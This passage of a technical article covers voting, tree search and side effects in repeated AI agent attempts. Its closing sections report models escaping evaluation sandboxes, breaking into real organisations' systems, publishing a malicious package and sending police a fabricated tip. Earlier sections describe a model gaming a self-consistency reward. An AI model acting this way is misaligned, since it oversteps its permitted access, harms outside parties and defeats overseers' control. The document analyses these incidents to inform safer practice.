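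The stricter rule worked much better for three of the four models, but it left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. It is a way of deciding when to abstain, so it suits a user who can pass the unanswered questions to a person. It doesn't solve any question the agent was getting wrong.

Agreement among answers is better evidence of accuracy for a strong model than for a weak one, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Bahuguna's. Suppose there are two possible answers and a model is right 80% of the time on each question. Three matching answers are then right with probability 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the probability is 7%. A developer needs to test the model on similar questions with known answers before treating agreement as a sign of accuracy.

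### Training for the vote

A developer who knows that users will take a majority vote over several attempts can train the model for that, just as for pass@k. Tang and colleagues again use a leave-one-out baseline, comparing the vote's reward with and without each attempt.

An attempt gets credit only if removing it could change the winner. Suppose three of five attempts give the right answer and the other two share a wrong one. Without one of the right attempts, the vote would tie and go wrong half the time, so each right attempt gets a credit of 0.5. If four are right, removing any one attempt leaves the winner unchanged, so none gets credit. If three attempts share a wrong answer and two are right, each wrong attempt gets −0.5, because without it the right answer would win half the time.

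For a question with two possible answers and n attempts, where n is odd, training for the vote multiplies the usual pass@1 gradient by

n × C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n − 1)/2)

This is n times the chance that the other attempts are tied. The weights for eleven attempts are very different from those for pass@11:

| Success probability (p) | Weight for a vote among 11 | Weight for pass@11 |
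|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.000000001 |

Training for the vote concentrates on questions that could go either way and almost ignores rare successes, which matter most for pass@k.

The measured benefits are small. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. Training for the vote slightly improved both single attempts and votes on the training problems. On the test problems, the model did slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way. A 70-billion-parameter model learned little from these problems, which were again too easy for it. On a harder collection, the two training methods gave similar results.

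### Rewarding agreement without known answers

Tang and colleagues checked the winning answer against a known solution. Other methods, such as TTRL, use no known solution and reward each attempt for matching the most common answer. This lets a model learn from questions nobody has answered, but it makes the model more likely to give whichever answer was already most common.

Suppose there are two possible answers to each question. On 70% of questions a model is right 60% of the time, and on the rest it is right 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 51%. If training continues until every attempt gives the answer that was more common at the start, pass@1 rises to 70%, which a majority vote over many attempts would have achieved before training. But the model is now wrong every time on the other 30% of questions. Its pass@8 falls from 98% to 70%, and neither voting nor a perfect verifier can recover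 the lost answers.

A model could also earn the reward without trying to solve anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model answering "0" to every mathematics problem would always agree with itself and so collect the full reward. Their argument doesn't show how often training ends that way.

Their alternative, CoVo, also takes the reasoning into account. At each step of an attempt, it measures how likely the model is to give each final answer the attempts reached. The reward is higher if the attempt's own answer is the most likely one at most steps and stays so from early on. A bonus for less predictable reasoning encourages the model to keep exploring. On a set of mathematics problems, CoVo raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 47.0% to 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for GRPO training with known answers.

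CoVo reduces the incentive to take the crudest shortcut, but its reward still comes entirely from the model's own judgement. If a model has a firm misconception, its reasoning may lead consistently towards the wrong answer from the first step, and CoVo would reward that reasoning.

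## Tree search over an agent's actions

An agent that books a flight or repairs a program takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil everything after it. With best-of-n selection, the verifier judges an attempt only at the end, and the user discards the good steps along with the bad one. Tree search makes choices along the way instead, by repeating a loop:

1. The model proposes several possible next actions.
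2. A search program tries each action, or another model predicts its result.
3. A scoring model estimates how promising each result is.
4. The program continues from the most promising point found so far.
5. If that branch goes badly, the program returns to an earlier point and tries another.

Suppose a task takes five steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt then succeeds 3% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts, which take 40 steps in total, succeeds 22% of the time. A search program that detected every wrong step immediately and retried it would finish after ten steps on average.

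Scoring models make mistakes, which accumulate from step to step. If half of the proposed steps are right, and the scoring model accepts every right step and a fifth of the wrong ones, then 83% of accepted steps are right, and five accepted steps in a row are all right only 40% of the time. The program can recover in some of the other cases if it later detects the problem and goes back to a point before the wrong step.

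Search also makes it easier to avoid repetition. In the earlier crash example, two separate attempts couldn't coordinate on different repairs, so the best shared policy fixed the crash 76% of the time. A search program can try repair A, run the tests, and go back to try repair B if they fail, so it always fixes the crash. The model still has to propose different actions. The program in *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) discards near-duplicates, such as two clicks on the same button a couple of pixels apart.

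### Why the option to go back favours bold steps

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out which option to try first when a searcher can try several and keep the best. This is the general form of the Pandora's box problem described earlier. The boxes can differ, so the searcher has to decide which to open next as well as when to stop.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value*. If the searcher already had a reward of exactly that size, opening the box would be worth no more and no less than stopping. The best plan is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. For a box that costs c and pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing,

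reservation value = R − c/p

Suppose an agent can take a risky branch that yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, or a safe branch that always yields 0.6. Trying either branch subtracts 0.03 from the agent's total reward. The reservation values are 1 − 0.03/0.3 = 0.90 for the risky branch and 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57 for the safe one, so an agent that can go back should try the risky branch first.

| Plan | Average result after costs |
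|---|---|
| Risky branch only | 0.27 |
| Safe branch only | 0.57 |
| Safe branch first, then the risky one | 0.66 |
| Risky branch first, then the safe one if it fails | 0.67 |

An agent that can take only one branch should choose the safe one. If it can go back, most of the gain comes from being able to try both branches, and trying the risky one first adds only about 0.01. That order is better because the agent can stop after the risky branch 30% of the time, whereas after the safe branch it is always worth trying the risky one too. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example.

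A reservation value depends only on the upper end of a box's rewards. If the risky branch gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 0 when it failed, its reservation value would still be 0.90. A box is worth opening early because its reward might be high enough to end the search.

This advice depends on being able to go back reliably and with little penalty. In the example, the risky branch is no longer the better start if going back carries a penalty of more than about 0.14, or if it fails more than a quarter of the time and leaves the agent with nothing.

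Weitzman also assumes that the rewards are independent and that the searcher can open every box. An agent's branches may fail together, for instance if they all rely on the same broken search tool. A step limit can favour caution, because the agent may run out of steps before it can try the safe branch.

### Scoring a branch by its average or its best outcome

A search program that explores several continuations of a branch has to combine their scores. Suppose one branch has four continuations that each score 0.6, and another has four that score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The first branch has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.33, but the second has the higher best score.

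Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, normally rates an action by the average score of the attempts that include it. Tang and colleagues use the best score instead. TTT-Discover also uses the best score when it chooses which earlier solutions to build on.

The best score is the right measure if repeating the same actions always gives the same result, because the agent can then return to the best continuation and ignore the rest. Tang and colleagues assume that computers behave this way. If the result depends on luck, such as whether a seller accepts an offer, the agent can't choose the good outcome, so the average score is more informative.

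Using the best score also exposes the search to the winner's curse described earlier. Suppose every continuation is really worth 0.5, and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of two scores then averages 0.61 and the best of eight averages 0.78, so a branch can look better just because the program has explored it more.

Tang and colleagues argue that when scores are averaged, earlier high scores can hide a disastrous step. But under their rule a branch's value can never fall, so one mistaken high score can also hide such a step. They try to reduce such errors by having the scoring model compare alternative actions side by side instead of scoring each separately.

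The system succeeded on about 77% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. It did better than methods that use a similar amount of computation to choose among whole attempts. The system also includes several other changes, so this result doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed.

### Searching on websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of tree search on realistic websites in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. At each decision, their program sampled 20 suggestions from the model and kept the five most common distinct actions. It then explored up to 20 states, as far as five actions ahead, and moved to the best one it found.

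GPT-4o scored states from screenshots, giving 1 if the agent had succeeded, 0.5 if it was on the way to success and 0 if it had failed. The program averaged 20 such scores for each state. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of real websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related benchmark WebArena.

The researchers also compared search with choosing among whole attempts, using the same scoring model on 200 of the tasks:

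| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no search | 24.5% |
| Best of several whole attempts | about 30% |
| Search, up to 5 states per decision | 32.0% |
| Search, up to 20 states per decision | 37.0% |
| Search with the benchmark's own success check as the score | 43.5% |

Making more whole attempts stopped improving results after about seven. Five whole attempts used about as much computation as the smaller search, which did slightly better. The last row shows that better scoring would help further. Judging each state once instead of 20 times lowered the larger search's success rate from 37.0% to 28.5%.

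Koh and colleagues warn that exploring 20 states could take up to 20 times as many model calls. In *ExACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that the same method used only 3.0 to 5.4 times as many tokens as an agent without search, depending on the website.

Going back was slow too. The browser's Back button can lose typed text or the position on the page, so Koh and colleagues reset the website and replayed every action up to the chosen point. *OS-Wizard* (2026) uses tree search to collect training data from specialised software. Returning to a state there took an average of 15.7 replayed actions with ordinary breadth-first search and 14.2 with saved checkpoints. The average fell to 2.7 once the program followed each branch without switching to another.

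Replaying can also fail if a page has changed. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tests the route back in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a saved copy. If a page doesn't match, the program cancels the return and leaves the main tab as it was.

Their results show that a poorly designed tree search can lower an agent's success rate. On 155 WebArena tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 54.8% of the time with several varied proposals per step but no tree search. Adding a basic tree search lowered this to 51.6%, a loss of five tasks. Better rules for choosing actions raised it to 58.7%, and the more careful way of going back raised it to 60.0%. On the full benchmark, the finished system needed to go back at least once in about 40% of the tasks it completed.

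### Letting the model decide when to go back

A search that always moves to the highest-scoring state may switch too often. A page halfway to the goal may show no sign of progress, so it gets a low score and the search leaves it too early. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead let the model decide after each action whether to continue or go back. To go back, the model picks an earlier state from a list, and the browser reloads that state's web address.

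They tested this on live websites with a limit of 16 steps, repeating each test three times. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

| Method | Mind2Web-Live: success | Mind2Web-Live: switches per task | WebVoyager: success | WebVoyager: switches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes back to a chosen state | 20.9% | 0 | 38.1% | 0 |
| Moves to the highest-scoring state | 21.2% | 8.1 | 39.8% | 5.3 |
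| Model decides when to go back | 24.1% | 5.0 | 44.3% | 3.2 |

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also did best when it made the decision itself, although some of its gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

In October 2026, Li, Cheng and colleagues went further in *TreeFlex* by training a model to run the whole search. The model has two roles. In one, it sees a short summary of every saved state, chooses a state and writes an instruction for what to do there. In the other, it sees only the path to that state and carries out the instruction. For programming tasks, the system also restores the saved version of the code.

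Li and colleagues do not score each state separately. They argue that such scores don't capture how a state's usefulness changes as the agent finds new evidence in other branches. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a bug may set some code aside, then want to return to it when a later test suggests the bug is there.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 54.9%. The same model solved 43.3% with FoldAgent, an earlier system that replaces finished side tasks with summaries, and 45.2% with a modified FoldAgent. On research questions that require finding evidence in many documents, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 41.5% for an agent that kept its whole history in one sequence. TreeFlex's lead was larger when each system made eight attempts (pass@8 of 66.0% against 56.0%), so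 searching within attempts doesn't remove the benefit of making several.

Training rewards a TreeFlex search as a whole. In a successful search, a step with an error, such as an invalid command, loses some or all of its reward. Every other step gets the same credit, including steps on branches the model later abandoned. The model can therefore learn to take steps that make sense only because it can go back.

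### What happens when the search is removed

Search takes a lot of compute, so developers often use it to produce training examples for a model that will work without it. In the two-branch example, this can go wrong if nothing in the prompt reveals whether the risky branch will succeed. A model that copies the first step of every search will always take the risky branch. Without search, it averages 0.27 when it could have averaged 0.57.

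Copying only the branch the search finally chose is better but still lowers the average reward. The risky branch then appears in 30% of the examples and the safe one in 70%, and a model that copies these proportions averages 0.48. If the developer keeps only examples with the full reward of 1, all of them show the risky branch succeeding, and the average falls back to 0.27.

One alternative is to train on the whole search, including the failed branches and the decisions to leave them. Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training GPT-4o on searches of a classified-ads website, then testing it without a search program:

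| Model | Success on all 234 tasks | Success on tasks not used in training | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 22.2% | – | 2.4 |
| Untrained, with search | 32.1% | – | 9.6 |
| Trained on final actions only | 31.2% | 12.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained on whole searches | 27.8% | 18.6% | 3.6 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on whole searches kept 87% of the search's performance, a figure that includes 35 tasks the model was trained on. It succeeded 80% of the time on those tasks. On new tasks it did much worse, though still better than the model trained on final actions.

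Even the comparison on new tasks is not quite fair. The first model trained on 65 tasks, but the second trained on only 35 of them because the researchers dropped the longest searches. The other 30 tasks therefore seem to count as new for the second model. They may have been easier than its other new tasks, since the researchers had picked searches that appeared to succeed. In a separate test on 169 tasks new to both models, both did better than the untrained model, and the one trained on whole searches gained more when allowed extra steps.

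Failed branches are not useful training data by themselves. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, ran tree searches inside a model that imitates websites, which avoids having to reset real ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples from these searches. Without search, it completed 6.0% of WebArena tasks (about 8 of 134) when trained on successful paths, 1.5% (about 2) when trained on examples of going back after a mistake, and 9.7% (about 13) when trained on both. The version trained only on going back gave up on branches too early. With so few successes, the advantage of combining the two kinds of example is uncertain.

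In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both single attempts and sets of five. They found that only about 0.1% of actions in human demonstrations of online shopping were exploratory, such as going back or opening the next page of results. They had GPT-4o produce demonstrations with more exploration, using a tree-shaped record of what it had tried, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the successful ones. A second stage taught the model when exploring was worthwhile by comparing the rewards that followed different actions.

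| Training | Average reward | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| Exploratory demonstrations | 0.632 | 0.795 |
| Exploratory demonstrations and second stage | 0.721 | 0.836 |
| IPR, an earlier method | 0.697 | 0.709 |

The exploratory demonstrations hardly changed the average but greatly improved the best of five. Single attempts became much better only after the second stage, and even then the lead over IPR was far smaller for one attempt than for five.

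The fully trained model earned a higher average reward than IPR on hard tasks (0.45 versus 0.23) but a lower one on easy tasks (0.89 versus 1.00). Guan and colleagues attribute the lower reward on easy tasks to unnecessary exploration. Their grouping exaggerates the contrast because they defined easy tasks as those on which IPR had scored 1, so no other model could have done better.

In all three studies, the agents could still go back on their own during the tests, for example with a Back button. The experiments therefore show how well a model does without a search program, but not how well it does when it cannot undo a wrong step, such as a mistaken payment. A model trained with search could do considerably worse in that case.

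## Side effects of discarded attempts outside a sandbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table and runs eight attempts. The user keeps the best booking, but seven other restaurants may still be holding a table. Discarding an attempt's result doesn't undo what the attempt did. Sent emails stay in people's inboxes, purchases still need paying for, and new records remain in the database.

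*Side effects* are changes to the world that remain after the user discards an attempt's result. They are not a problem when an attempt only writes a proof or runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose changes the user can throw away. Most of the experiments described so far met one of these conditions, so a failed attempt used little more than computation.

### How harm adds up

If each attempt independently has probability h of doing something harmful, then over n attempts

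chance of at least one harmful act = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If each attempt has a chance h = 1% of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 8% for eight attempts and 63% for a hundred. The formula is the same as the one for pass@k, with harm in place of success, so repetition can make a rare accident likely just as it can a rare success. To keep the overall chance below 1% for a hundred attempts, each attempt's chance must be below about one in 10,000.

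Attempts by one model are often not independent. For example, a misleading web page might cause the same harmful mistake in every attempt on 1% of tasks and in none on the rest. Only 1% of sets of a hundred attempts would then include any harmful acts, but each of those sets would include a hundred. The average is one harmful act per set, the same as if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of the mistake, so correlation doesn't reduce the expected total.

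To decide how many attempts to make, a user can subtract the harm done by all of them from the value of the best result:

expected net value = V × (1 − (1 − p)^n) − n × H

Here V is the value of a correct result, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per attempt in the same units. With V = 100, p = 0.3 and H = 1, the tenth attempt adds 1.2 to the expected value of the best result and 1 to the harm, so it is just worth making. The eleventh adds only 0.8 to the expected value, so the user should stop at ten, where the net value is 87.2. Fifty attempts would make success almost certain, but the net value would fall to 50.

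Harm enters this formula in the same way the cost of an attempt did earlier, but other people often bear it. If the user pays only for computation, at 0.01 per attempt, making 23 attempts looks best to the user. The net value of that plan is about 77 after subtracting everyone's losses.

Running the attempts one at a time does much better. A user who stops at the first success needs 3.3 attempts on average, for a net value of 96.7. (The formula also assumes that each attempt does the same amount of harm. A website can easily handle one extra visitor, but thousands of attempts at once might overload it.)

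### Why harm favours careful attempts

Suppose an agent can work in a careful style, which succeeds 30% of the time and does an average harm of 1, or a bold style, which succeeds 40% of the time and does an average harm of 4. The bold style might change settings on a live system without asking, for example. With a correct result still worth 100, the net values are:

| Attempts | Careful style | Bold style |
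|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 56.0 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| 8 | 86.2 | 66.3 |

The bold style is better for up to three attempts, and the careful style is better for four or more. Changing one attempt from careful to bold always adds 3 to the harm. If it is the only attempt, the change also adds 10 to the expected value of the result. But if there are seven other careful attempts, the extra chance of success matters only when all seven fail, which happens 8% of the time, so the change adds only 0.8 to the expected value.

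Earlier, more attempts favoured the style with more variable scores, because the user could simply discard the low-scoring ones. Outside a sandbox, discarding an attempt doesn't undo any damage it caused. A developer should therefore encourage attempts to vary in their ideas, such as which algorithm to try, while keeping their actions on other people's systems cautious.

Ordinary pass@k training doesn't do this, because the reward depends only on the result. It favours the bold style for every k, since 40% is more than 30%. A developer could correct the reward by giving each attempt credit for what it adds to the best of the others, then subtracting all the harm it causes. The hard part is measuring that harm, because a test suite can check a program but doesn't record the emails the agent sent while writing it.

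An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that rewarding results alone can make models more harmful. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment studied cheating in general and did not compare training for one attempt with training for several.

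### Giving each attempt its own copy

The most direct way to prevent side effects on a computer is to give each attempt its own copy of everything it might change. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code saves snapshots of individual files, but these do not capture changes made by commands, such as installing a software package. Copying a whole virtual machine captures everything but is too slow for an agent that may start a new branch at every step.

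Their alternative, called a branch context, has three stages:

1. *Fork.* The system freezes the original files and creates several branches, each with its own view of the files and its own group of running processes.
2. *Explore.* The branches run at the same time and cannot see or change one another's work. When a branch first modifies a file, the system copies that file into the branch's private storage. Unmodified files stay shared.
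3. *Commit or abort.* A successful branch commits, which applies all its changes to the original at once. The system then cancels the other branches, because they started from files that are now out of date. A branch that fails aborts, and the system deletes its private storage.

A branch can also create its own branches, which tree search requires. In best-of-n, the first success may not be the best, so the accompanying software library can wait for all the attempts and commit the one with the highest score.

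In early tests, creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, regardless of the number of existing files. Committing a small change took less than a millisecond, and larger changes took longer. A language model usually needs seconds to choose an action, so isolation at these speeds adds almost nothing to the time an attempt takes. These measurements cover the file system, which is already available. Full control over the processes would need a new function in Linux, which Wang and Zheng have proposed.

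A branch context covers files, processes and, with the proposed function, memory, but it can't recall a message that has already left the machine. If an attempt sends an email, pays a bill or changes a database on another company's server, deleting the branch removes only the local record of the action. That could make matters worse, because the user may no longer be able to find out what happened.

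One solution is to separate preparing an action from carrying it out. For instance, eight attempts can each write an email, but the system sends only the one the user selects. This works when the outside action comes last, but not when an attempt needs a response before it can continue, as when an agent asks a seller for a lower price.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Such actions also cause a problem for tree search, which relies on returning to earlier states. If a search program places an order in one branch and then goes back to try another, the order still exists, so the program can't restore the earlier state. Dihan and colleagues argue that previous tree searches for websites, including the one by Koh and colleagues, assumed that every action was reversible. Their program, WebOperator, tries to identify irreversible actions.

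It separates temporary changes, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from persistent ones, such as submitting a form, deleting an item or logging out. Before each action, the program guesses which kind of change it will cause from what is visible on the page. It treats links as safe, but most buttons and the Enter key as possibly destructive, unless a label such as "search" or "back" suggests otherwise.

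After the action, WebOperator checks its guess about the action's effect against the requests that the browser sent. Browsers normally use one type of request to fetch information and others to submit or delete it. If the browser sent a type that usually changes data, WebOperator marks every earlier state as invalid and continues the search from the current page, which becomes the root of a new tree.

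WebOperator also tries safe actions first and puts off destructive ones until there is a good reason to take one. After pruning, its list of possible next actions has at most one destructive action, since taking any of them would end the current search tree.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the tasks in the full WebArena benchmark. This figure doesn't show how much harm the precautions prevented, because the benchmark measures completed tasks and the system includes many other improvements. WebArena also uses copies of websites, where a mistaken order does no real harm.

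WebOperator's second check happens only after the action, so it stops the program from relying on a state that no longer exists but does not reverse the change. Its rules can also misclassify actions. Some badly designed websites change data when a user follows a link, which WebOperator would classify as safe. Others use the type of request meant for changing data to run an ordinary search, and WebOperator would then discard a tree that was still good.

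### Trying actions in a simulation

A program can avoid taking most real actions by predicting their results with a *world model*, such as the imitation of websites in WebSynthesis.

Suppose an agent simulates a hundred plans and carries out only the one with the best predicted result. If each real attempt has a 1% chance of doing harm, the whole search has a 1% chance of doing harm, compared with 63% if the agent had carried out all hundred plans.

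But the predictions can be wrong. A world model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time predicts a whole ten-step plan correctly only about 60% of the time. Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome out of a hundred also brings back the winner's curse, because the world model is likely to have overrated that plan. And a model that predicts only the next page will miss side effects that don't appear on it, such as a message sent to a thousand customers.

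Simulating only a short way ahead reduces these errors. A program could simulate several options, take one real action, look at the result and simulate again from there. It would then follow a single path of real actions instead of a hundred.

### Evaluation runs that affected real systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which tests of their models affected real organisations. These cases arose in evaluation runs and other internal uses, rather than in rejected branches of a best-of-n selection or tree search, so they can't be used to estimate how often discarded attempts cause harm. The runs were similar to discarded attempts, however, in that the developers wanted little more than a score or some test data from each one and expected nothing else to remain.

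On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models taking a test of hacking ability had left their isolated environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to the test. They had also used accounts on four other services.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), side effects also passed between runs. Runs that were supposed to be independent left notes in a shared internal service, where other runs found and used them. This activity became so heavy that the service broke down on July 4. The formulas for pass@k assume that attempts do not affect one another, which was not true here.

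Much of the activity came from tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes during the incident. An attempt at an impossible task can't improve the best result, so even a small expected harm makes it not worth running, and a model whose failures can do harm needs a way to give up.

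OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

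In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The public registry removed the package automatically, but the model had already used it to get into a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

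Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a set of a hundred attempts has a 0.4% chance of such an incident, but a developer making hundreds of thousands of attempts should expect several. This rate is an average, and the risk was spread unevenly, with one evaluation producing four of the six incidents.

On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The company had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, even when there were strong signs that the targets were real.

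The researchers restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run, but it usually continued the attack when restarted. One safe attempt is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe.

The researchers also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. If eight independent attempts each had a 30% chance of taking such an action, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so these percentages are not estimates for ordinary use.

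The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) were much less severe. Claude worked around restrictions on data access, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

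Claude Haiku 4.5 caused one such side effect without any hacking. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on July 18. One page belonged to a site that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone who might know about a case and submitted a made-up tip. Discarding the example task could not undo this, because the police had already received the tip. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

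*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In August, Anthropic had already asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter rules. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also check that each task is solvable and monitor runs so that they can stop any that go out of bounds. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

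Anthropic says hacking tests are especially likely to cause such incidents because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and because developers run them many thousands of times. Both reasons could also apply to a large best-of-n search on a hard task. A developer who uses live websites for such a search would need similar precautions, although an agent that has only run offline may behave differently on a real website.
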